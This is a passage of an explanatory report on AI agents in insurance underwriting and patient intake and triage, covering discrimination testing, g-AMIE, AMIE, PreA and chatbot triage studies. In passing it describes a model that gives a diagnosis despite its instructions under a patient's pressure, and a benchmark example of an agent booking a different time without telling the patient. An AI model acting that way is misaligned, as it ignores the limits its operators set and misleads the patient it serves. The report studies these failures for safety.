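AIG has also used these models on whole portfolios. The models helped it decide which accounts to renew first when it took over business from another insurer, Everest. For a new syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, AIG used them to check whether a portfolio of insurance programmes matched the risks the syndicate wanted. An error in a check like that could affect far more policies than an error in one submission.

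The published results measure volume. Lexington's submissions rose 26% in a year, and it has received more than 370,000 towards a goal of 500,000 by 2030. Zaffino said AIG was handling the extra submissions without additional staff. If Lexington's team stayed the same size, each submission now gets about a fifth less human time. That is harmless if agents have taken over the typing and looking up, but not if underwriters are reading less of each file. AIG's figures don't show which has happened, and the policies are too recent for claims to show it.

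### Discrimination

Zaffino also described the agents' analysis as "not biased in any way". An insurer would need to test such a claim, because an agent can discriminate even when it isn't given anyone's race or religion. A broker might write that a shop serves the local Somali community, or the applicant's name might suggest her background. A rule engine has no field for these details, but a language model reads them and may associate them with risk. Outside data can have the same effect, because in a segregated city a postcode or a credit score is partly a measure of race. Colorado regulates such data for some types of insurance (see "What the law keeps for a person").

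Paired testing is one way to look for discrimination. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains how US housing investigators use it. Buyers with similar finances but, for example, different races approach the same agent, and the investigators compare the homes each is offered. The paper also describes an earlier audit in which GPT-4 steered home-seekers by race.

The same method works on applications. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested language models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and other risk details, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on insurance applications. Neither of the underwriting experiments above included one, although Roy and Singh recommend fairness audits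 before any live use.

An insurer could run thousands of such pairs cheaply before launch. It should vary the clues in the free text as well as the names, compare prices as well as decisions, and run each pair several times. But paired tests wouldn't detect an agent that overrates the risk in a mostly Black neighbourhood, because it would do so for both names in the pair.

To find that kind of unfairness, the insurer has to compare results between groups. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for cover, and experts have established which applicants are sound risks:

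| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applicants | 800 | 600 |
| Sound applicants the agent would refuse | 40 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| Unsound applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Unsound applicants the agent would accept | 20 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Total accepted | 780 (78%) | 580 (58%) |

The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, mostly because Group B has fewer sound applicants. If the agent refused only 5% of sound applicants in Group B, it would accept 61% of the group, and the gap would still be 17 points. The rate at which the agent refuses sound applicants is a clearer sign of unfair treatment, because it is twice as high in Group B. The insurer could make the approval rates equal by accepting 200 more unsound applicants from Group B, but the 60 sound applicants the agent refused would still have no cover.

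The approval gap still deserves attention because the experts' idea of a sound risk may be unfair, for instance if it relies on credit scores that reflect past discrimination.

Error rates are harder to measure than approval rates. An insurer never learns whether the people it refused would have made claims, so experts have to reassess a sample of refusals without seeing names or other clues. The sample has to be large. With 100 sound applicants per group, the margin of error on the five-point gap would be about seven points, so the insurer could easily miss the gap.

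*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) uses a similar measure on 2019 US mortgage data to find groups with high refusal rates among applicants whose debts were manageable for their income. It compares 115 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and age. Combinations matter because a gap that affects older Black women, for example, can disappear in the average for all women. Manageable debt is only a rough sign that an applicant will repay, but comparing refusals among these applicants is fairer than comparing approval rates alone.

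Prices need to be tested separately from approvals, because an applicant can get cover and still pay too much. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited the interest rates of an online lender whose pricing did not use race or gender. Among equally risky borrowers, women on average got worse rates than men, while Black borrowers got better rates than other groups. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume it knows which group an algorithm will disadvantage, or that leaving out a protected trait makes prices fair.

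That audit had to estimate borrowers' race and gender because US law bars lenders from collecting them for most loans other than mortgages. Such estimates can make racial gaps look smaller than they are. Insurers that don't record these traits face the same problem. The audit also found that a model could reduce the gaps by taking race and gender into account, but US law would not permit a lender to use such a model.

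### Which underwriting steps can run at level 3

Sorting submissions suits level 3 if the agent can only send a case to a team or move it up the queue. The insurer can undo a wrong routing within hours, provided no submission waits beyond a fixed deadline. The agent should not turn away business that appears to fall outside what the insurer wants to cover. In Snorkel AI's tests in 2025, models got that judgment right only 62% of the time on average, compared with 77% for classifying the business. Newer models probably do better, but a firm that receives an automatic "no" may never learn it was a mistake. As with claims, the insurer should compare waiting times between groups.

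An agent can also ask for missing data by itself. An unnecessary question takes the applicant a few minutes, whereas guessing the answer can lead to a bad policy. The agentic design's results on missing facts are encouraging, but some models ask poor questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked an average of 1.6 questions per task that the simulated underwriter couldn't answer, against 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The insurer should cap the number of requests and pass the file to a person when the agent reaches the cap, so that the applicant doesn't get stuck answering questions.

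An agent can make minor policy changes without a person, such as correcting a spelling or updating an email address, if they don't affect the risk or the price and the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. Changing the insured building's address should involve a person, because the new address may be on a flood plain. A fixed list in code should determine which fields count as minor.

Setting terms, declining an applicant and binding a policy should stay at level 2. An agent can propose a price, but the insurer's rating software should calculate it. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language* (2025) lists weak actuarial ability among the common failings of the models it tested. The underwriter should see which facts raised the price and where each came from, so she can question a surcharge based on a remark in the broker's email.

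Small standard policies with low limits could move to level 3 later. The insurer should first run the agent in shadow mode on its own submissions to measure what share of the policies the agent would issue are wrong acceptances. Coded limits like those in *Governing the Edge* should apply to every case, and people should still make the decisions to refuse. Large or unusual risks should stay at level 2.

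## Taking a patient's history

If an intake agent never asks about a symptom, the clinician may never learn of it, and the note can still look complete. An underwriting agent can often look up a missing fact in outside records, but a patient's symptoms may not be in any record.

Patients don't always mention their most important problem first, and some start with whatever is easiest to describe. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) cites a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the physician described the main problem differently in 32.6% of cases. That doesn't show which of them was right, but a useful record would contain both versions. The paper also describes an experiment with 20 family doctors. When the doctors asked whether there was "something else" to discuss, they left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits,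 and the visits took no longer. An agent can easily ask the same question.

Sorin and Klang propose judging intake agents by the share of patients whose main concern the summary omits or describes wrongly. Published results seldom include that figure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that most evaluations have measured diagnostic accuracy or user satisfaction rather than how completely the chatbot collected the history.

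### g-AMIE: an interview without advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for interviewing patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"). It takes the history but leaves diagnosis and treatment to a physician, because the law generally reserves those for licensed professionals. It consists of three agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

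The dialogue agent first asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it can draw up a list of possible diagnoses, which it does not show the patient. It then asks narrower questions to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks her to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will read the conversation.

The guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues added it because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one despite its instructions. The agent looks for a diagnosis of this patient or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a drug, a test or a change in diet. If it finds any such advice, it revises the reply, up to three times per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long. A clinic should decide what happens if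 the third version still contains such advice. The simplest fallback is a fixed sentence saying that a physician will answer the question. The clinic also needs a separate route for emergencies, because a strict filter might block advice to call an ambulance.

After the interview, the note-writing agent writes a standard clinical note one part at a time: the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note and message beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The interview therefore runs without a person, but the diagnosis and plan are at level 2.

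### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with patient actors in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice, write a note and draft a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had done the interview.

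| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |

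The table does not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at their ordinary work. Physicians usually form and discuss a diagnosis as they take the history, but the physicians tested here had to hold it back and consult by text, with no training in either.

The figures for advice also depend on one evaluator's judgment of each consultation. Three people who earlier labelled 1,309 turns of AMIE's conversations agreed on only 80% of them. The evaluators found no case in which g-AMIE definitely gave advice, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 5%.

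A guardrail that checks for advice cannot detect questions the dialogue agent failed to ask. Each scenario had ten red-flag symptoms, which could point to something serious. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A good clinician would not ask about all ten every time, so the 35.8% that g-AMIE did not cover is not an error rate. But a clinic could choose a few essential questions for each complaint and use ordinary code to keep the interview open until the patient has answered or declined to answer them.

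The reviewing physician's edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so the reviewers had less room to improve them than they had with the clinicians' notes. The reviewers did find other problems, often adding tests or more urgent care and consistently correcting invented details. Even so, independent evaluators thought that the reviewer had failed to edit the message properly in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

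Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. That comparison uses consultation times from an earlier study, and a spoken consultation might be quicker than a typed one. The review is still substantial work, taking about 12 minutes if a full text consultation takes 20. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review.

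One of its errors resembles the misread invoice date in the burst hose claim. The note-writing agent left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that symptom was missing. The patient's check could not prevent this kind of error, because she confirms the dialogue agent's summary before the note is written. A clinic could also let her check the factual part of the final note.

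### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports how real patients used a different version of AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google funded the study and employs many of its authors. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. Unlike g-AMIE, this version ended the chat by telling patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss at the appointment.

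A physician watched every conversation live by screen-sharing and had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if AMIE's behaviour seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure, five because the system failed, and two because their complaints were outside the study's scope.

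The supervisors stopped no conversations, but they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. None of these remarks counted as a safety stop, but without supervisors, nobody would have made them during or right after the chat.

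The study's safety results come from a carefully selected group of patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. Participants also had to be existing patients of the clinic, with English as their main language, a single complaint and a computer. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant or with a mental health complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits, but most participants were younger.

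Even after this screening, one patient turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern and another a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. An intake agent therefore can't rely on the booking to keep unsuitable patients away. It needs to check whether each case is within its scope, and pass the patient to staff as soon as it finds that the case isn't.

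#### Diagnoses and missing context

The researchers checked patients' records eight weeks later to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included the right one for 88 of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment (90%), and had ranked it first for 55 (56%). Such a list can help a clinician prepare, but an agent that acted on its first choice would have been wrong for 43 patients.

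The 90% may also be somewhat too high. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, without a confirming test. Their clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list could have influenced the diagnosis that researchers later scored it against. AMIE did slightly worse on the 46 diagnoses that a test confirmed, though the difference could be due to chance.

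Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally good, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine patients and see their medical records. They also had AMIE's transcript.

AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, but higher confidence was not associated with more accurate diagnoses. A clinic therefore shouldn't use a similar score to decide which histories a clinician can skip.

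#### Whether anyone read the output

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment. AMIE ran outside the clinic's records system, so staff had to store and email each transcript. Clinicians rated AMIE helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, clinicians said that patients arrived better organised and that they themselves could spend more of the visit on advice.

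A history that nobody reads can be worse than no history, because a patient who has already typed that she gets breathless on the stairs may assume that her doctor knows and not mention it again. The records system should alert the clinician to any unread history, and the agent should tell the patient to repeat anything important.

After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. No conversations were stopped for safety, but because each model handled only about 50, the rate of conversations needing a stop could be as high as 6% for either model.

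### Agents that patients used alone

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a Chinese intake chatbot that worked without a live supervisor. PreA took the patient's history by voice or text and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The trial randomised patients at two busy hospitals in western China and analysed 2,069 of them. Some used PreA alone on a phone, some used it with help from staff, and some went straight to the specialist. The trial is more independent than Google's studies, although two of the paper's authors work for the technology company Tencent.

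Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the PreA chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who had help from staff did no better than those who used it alone. Specialists spent 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with about four seconds for each control report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. Each patient spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Over a shift of 28 patients, the specialist would save half an hour, and the patients would spend a total of more than an hour and a half using the chatbot.

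Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with their specialist, but they knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Specialists unsurprisingly preferred PreA's reports to the control reports, which contained only age and sex. The trial did not measure how many important symptoms the chatbot missed, and shorter consultations are not necessarily better. The trial also excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone whose condition made them unsuitable for a chatbot.

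Before the trial, the team tried training PreA further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. In simulations, experts rated its histories 3.86 out of 5 after this training, compared with 4.56 without it. The retrained version had learned people's mistakes, as does an agent tuned to match an insurer's adjusters. It skipped recommended questions and copied some clinicians' unfriendly tone.

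#### Preparing patients for a visit

Google has also run a randomised study of an agent with a narrower job, preparing patients for a doctor's visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the agent with a chatbot that used the same model but had minimal instructions. The agent asked for some background but not a full history, explained what to expect and helped the patient choose questions for the doctor.

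The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 American adults, who used the agents in Google's health app. People abandoned 42.3% of these conversations. In Boston, only 12.3% of patients who started did not finish, but the Boston patients were paid, had an appointment and had a physician on the call. A clinic that replaces its intake staff with an agent should therefore expect many unfinished histories. Its software should save each partial history, mark the unanswered questions, and alert staff to finish the interview.

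Clinicians reviewed a sample of the completed conversations and judged the preparation agent comprehensive at every step in 67.2% of its conversations, compared with 50.6% for the control chatbot. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the better result came from the instructions alone. Safety ratings were similar for the two. In 6.3% of the preparation agent's conversations, at least one step did not receive a clearly positive safety rating. The reviewers did not see the abandoned conversations, which may have been worse.

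Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a clinic can't use high satisfaction scores as evidence that its agent takes good histories. Patients can judge whether an agent was polite and clear, but they seldom know which questions it should have asked.

#### Services already in use

Some companies already use patient-facing agents, with different kinds of supervision. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, whose chatbot interviews patients first, then suggests diagnoses and treatments for a clinician to review. The French company Alan assigned each conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a doctor who had to rate every reply within 15 minutes, and it kept high-risk conversations away from the chatbot. Checking every reply catches errors sooner than reading a note the next day, but it takes so much of the doctor's time that the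 service can't grow without hiring more doctors.

Some evidence from large intake services concerns predictive models rather than language models. Sorin and Klang describe a study in which GPT-4 sorted 1,000 written descriptions of patients' needs about as well as an older classifier. The large live service in the same study used the classifier, so its record doesn't show how GPT-4 would perform with patients.

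### Errors in the summary

An agent can ask the right questions and still leave out some of the answers when it writes the note. In another study that Sorin and Klang cite, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes and left out clinically relevant information in 47% of them. That study used existing notes rather than intake conversations, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In a small pilot at a children's emergency department, families and physicians liked ChatGPT-4's summaries, but clinicians noticed missing details about earlier visits.

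A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. If a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "symptoms caused by anxiety", her guess has become a finding. In a hypothetical example from Sorin and Klang, a patient has been tired for months and has slept badly since a shift change three weeks ago. In its summary, the agent puts the start of the tiredness at the shift change, and the patient corrects it. Without her correction, the clinician might blame the new shifts and not look for other causes.

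Showing the patient a summary is a useful check because she knows facts that no reviewer at the clinic can look up. But she may approve it without reading closely, and she cannot notice that the agent skipped a question if she didn't know to expect it. The note should mark each symptom as present, denied or not asked about, because a clinician who reads "no chest pain" may not ask about it, even if the agent never did.

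### Patients who speak instead of typing

*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) defines voice agents as language-model systems that understand and produce natural speech in real time. In many of them, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Speech helps people who type slowly, as many older patients in the Boston study did, but it adds errors that text doesn't have.

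One problem is that patients interrupt. Ufonia, which makes clinical voice agents, and researchers from Newcastle University examined 35 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery. In 20 of the calls, the patient and the agent talked over each other during a part that mattered for safety. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) then simulated interruptions with four language models fast enough for a phone service to use.

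In one test, the simulated patient said "no" or changed the subject as the agent began asking about redness in the eye. The agent should have asked the whole question again. It failed to do so in 0% to 83.3% of trials, depending on the model and the type of interruption. In another test, the patient asked about sensitivity to light, then changed the subject halfway through the agent's answer. None of the four models gave the full required advice in any of 30 trials. Without interruptions, three models never failed and the fourth failed four times.

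An abrupt change of subject was the rarest kind of interruption in the real calls, accounting for three of the 27 overlaps. But a patient who misses the advice on when to seek help may not know that there was any. Adding "sorry to interrupt" to the patient's words helped some models recover but made one recover less well. Clinics can't expect patients to word their interruptions to suit the model, but ordinary code can record which required questions and warnings the patient heard in full and make the agent return to the others. Ufonia sells voice agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate these failures.

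#### Sounds, accents and languages

Speech recognition can also lose an answer before the language model receives it. *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, a systematic review, describes a test of Google's and Amazon's systems on 36 re-enacted consultations. The systems got about 12% of words wrong overall, but they misrecognised 94.7% and 98.7% of clinically relevant non-word sounds, such as an "mm-hm" that means yes. The data date from 2021, and newer systems may do much better. A voice agent should still repeat important answers back to the patient, for example "You said yes, you are allergic to penicillin. Is that right?"

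In its paper *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), Hippocratic AI describes the voice agents it sells for lower-risk tasks, such as calls after a hospital stay. When the software mishears a patient or picks up someone else in the room, the agent asks a targeted question to clear up the confusion. The company also tuned its synthetic voice to several Arabic dialects, which may make the agent easier for patients to understand but doesn't show that it can understand those dialects.

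The Boston clinic study and the visit-preparation study both required English, so the Google studies provide little evidence about language barriers. Sorin and Klang cite research on children's emergency visits in which a smaller share of interpreting errors could have affected care when a professional interpreted than when an informal interpreter or no interpreter was used. They recommend that AI intake also offer trained interpreters. Before launching in a new language, a clinic should have native speakers with different accents act out the same cases, then compare the AI's notes with what the speakers said. Patients should check the summary in their own language, even if the clinician receives a translation.

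### Booking appointments

Booking and prescription requests need less medical judgment, but the agent changes records as well as writing them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that do this work for patients. Under its scoring guide, an agent gets the lowest mark if it books without the patient's confirmation, orders the wrong medicine, or arranges a video appointment after the patient has refused one. An agent also scores poorly if the patient agrees to 2:30 pm, a tool fails, and the agent books 9:30 am without telling the patient. These are examples from the guide, not errors observed in the benchmark's tests.

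A clinic can prevent most of these booking errors with code that stores the date, time, clinician and type of appointment the patient confirmed, and blocks any booking that differs. With this check, booking can run at level 3. Finding the right type of appointment is harder, because the two out-of-scope patients in Boston had booked under reasons that did not match their real concerns. The agent should ask an open question about the reason for the visit and pass unclear answers to staff.

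### Mental health

None of the main patient studies above supports unsupervised mental health intake. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them, even in simulations. The PreA trial and the visit-preparation study also excluded people with known mental health conditions. Therabot, a mental health chatbot that Vedadi and colleagues describe, combined automatic checks with human monitoring. Clinicians could take over within minutes, so its results apply to a service with staff on duty.

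Patients may also find it hard to confide in software. Fewer than half of the Boston patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. A patient with these doubts may leave out drug use, violence at home or thoughts of suicide, and the agent would record an incomplete history that raises no alarm.

An ordinary intake agent will still encounter these patients, as happened in the Boston study, because people book for headaches or poor sleep and then mention despair. The agent should then stop its questions and connect the patient to a trained person during the same conversation, not just promise that someone will read the transcript later. The clinic should not run the agent when no such person is on duty.

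## Judging how urgent a patient's case is

A gap in a patient's history does less harm if a clinician sees her soon, but how soon depends on how urgent her case is judged to be. If an agent wrongly tells a woman with chest pain that she can wait until Thursday, she could die before anyone at the clinic reads the conversation. The Boston study of AMIE could not test this step because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies (see "Taking a patient's history").

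### Why rare emergencies are hard to find

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a system recognises, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly identifies as such. Suppose 1,000 people contact a clinic, 20 of them have an emergency, and the agent's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The agent misses 2 of the 20 emergencies and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980 people. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about one in six, are for real emergencies.

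This agent is 90% accurate overall. A system that told all 1,000 people they had no emergency would be 98% accurate but would miss all 20 emergencies.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of emergencies than a clinic sees. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models had an overall accuracy of 89% on written cases, half of which needed an emergency department. If half of the clinic's 1,000 contacts were emergencies, the agent above would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so nine in ten alarms would be real. Nurses who expected that rate in the clinic would find that only one in six alarms was real.

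Because emergencies are rare, it also takes a long time to show that an agent is safe. By the 3/n rule, a clinic would need 300 emergencies without a miss to show that its agent misses fewer than 1 in 100. At 20 emergencies per 1,000 contacts, that takes 15,000 contacts. Staff would have to follow up the patients the agent rated as non-urgent, since any missed emergencies would be among them.

### Chatbots on written cases

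Most of the evidence on language models comes from written cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three general chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026. A panel of five clinicians had already decided the right level of care for each question. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

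Mostly the same researchers ran a similar test, scored by psychiatrists, with 90 questions about depression in old age (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for late-life depression*). A third study, *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026), gave one model the same cases with different instructions about whom it was answering. The table counts only the cases that needed urgent care.

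| Cases | System | Urgent cases | Urgency rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |
| Depression in old age | GPT-5.5 Instant | 30 | 17% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 27% |
| | Seed2.0 Pro (Doubao) | 30 | 37% |
| Shoulder and elbow | GPT-5.2 Instant, answering a patient | 24 | 42% |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant, advising a surgeon | 24 | 13% |

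The samples are small. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% error rate is four errors in 50, so its true rate on such questions could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. The questions were also designed as a stress test, so they don't represent what patients normally ask.

The depression results are worse, perhaps because older people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, for example by giving away possessions or talking about being a burden. In the shoulder and elbow results, the model missed more emergencies when the prompt asked for patient-friendly language, even though the medical facts were identical. A clinic should therefore test an agent with the exact instructions it will use with patients.

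A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, had gpt-4o-mini choose among ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance, for symptoms described in Japanese. Setting the model to its least random mode roughly doubled the agreement between repeated runs on urgent cases, to more than 90%. But in every experimental condition, at least 99.7% of its answers to urgent cases recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, it usually chose self-care.

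That failure rate is weak evidence about current chatbots because the model is old and small, it was prompted to behave like a layperson, and no panel of clinicians checked the standard for a correct answer. The result does show why a clinic can't treat consistency as evidence of safety.

Building a system for one medical purpose doesn't guarantee better results. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* describes a small model for communicating with bladder cancer patients, which a hospital could run on its own machines. The model rated urgency too low in 20.4% of 54 written scenarios and gave unsafe reassurance in 9.3%. The other models in the comparison did better. The designers required a nurse to review the model's output.

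### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the company said that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" but could recommend how urgently to see a clinician. People with emergencies will use it despite the disclaimer.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each case. In 33 of 64 answers (52%) to the clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once.

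Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the chatbot identified a blood result as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot never rated the urgency too low.

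The chatbot's suicide warning was inconsistent. When a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case. When the same case also listed normal blood tests, the banner appeared in none of them, although blood tests don't measure the risk of suicide.

Other researchers questioned the 52%. The original test made the chatbot answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of each case on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

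| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers that were scored as not urgent enough still advised patients to seek care. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Two of the six models also acted as judges, which had to reduce that advice to a single letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe.

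The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people. But conditional advice leaves the last decision to a sick person at home, who may misread the meter or fall asleep before checking it. It is much safer if someone contacts the patient an hour later to ask for the reading, but a consumer chatbot has no staff to do this.

Written cases also leave out the patient's part in the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to controlled studies in which people left out symptoms or misapplied correct advice. A clinic could copy the design of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios, let some of them consult a chatbot, and scored the level of care each person chose, not the chatbot's answer.

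### Real messages from patients

Performance can fall sharply when patients write the messages themselves. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing the tools' answers and found hazards in 165 messages. These included heart and nerve symptoms, problems in pregnancy, drug use and mental health crises, so the category is wider than emergencies.

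| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (32%) | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 (30%) | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 (2%) | 10 |
| Keyword rules | 10 (6%) | 32 |
| Simple statistical model, tuned to miss little | 141 (85%) | 1,317 |

On 41 physician-written cases, GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81%. The real messages used simpler and much more colloquial language. Giving the models similar messages with the correct labels raised both to 100% on the physician-written cases, but on the real messages GPT-5.5 fell to 26% and Claude to 22%. A clinic that had tested this change only on physician-written cases would have adopted it and missed more hazards.

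The tools saw one message each and could not ask questions, so they might do better with a full interview. These patients also averaged four emergency department visits a year, far more than most people. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, a health company, but they concluded that none of the tools, including a decision-support system already in use, was accurate enough to work without a physician.

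The tuned statistical model passed 73% of messages to a clinician and still missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages. Picking 73% of the messages at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards, and the model caught only 12 percentage points more. A clinic with results like these should have a person read every message and use the software only to set the order.

### Rule-based software with live patients

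Triage software is already routine in health care. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* lists Britain's NHS 111, Germany's 116117, Sweden's 1177 and Australia's Healthdirect among the national services that rely on it. The triage software used in general practice has mostly followed fixed rules or decision trees.

For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 that followed real patients using these tools. They found only four, all of rule-based systems. No study of a language model or other machine-learning system qualified.

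Across four studies, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies counted errors differently. The 2% came from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The 17.2% came from a study in Finland, where researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found that none had compromised patient safety. None of the studies measured patient harm systematically or compared errors between groups such as men and women.

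*Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) reports a larger test in a Turkish emergency department. Stable adults who had walked in chose one of 11 complaints on a tablet and answered yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious signs. A "yes" to any serious sign set the patient's category at that level, and later answers could not lower it. Emergency doctors then assessed the same 2,274 patients without seeing the app's result.

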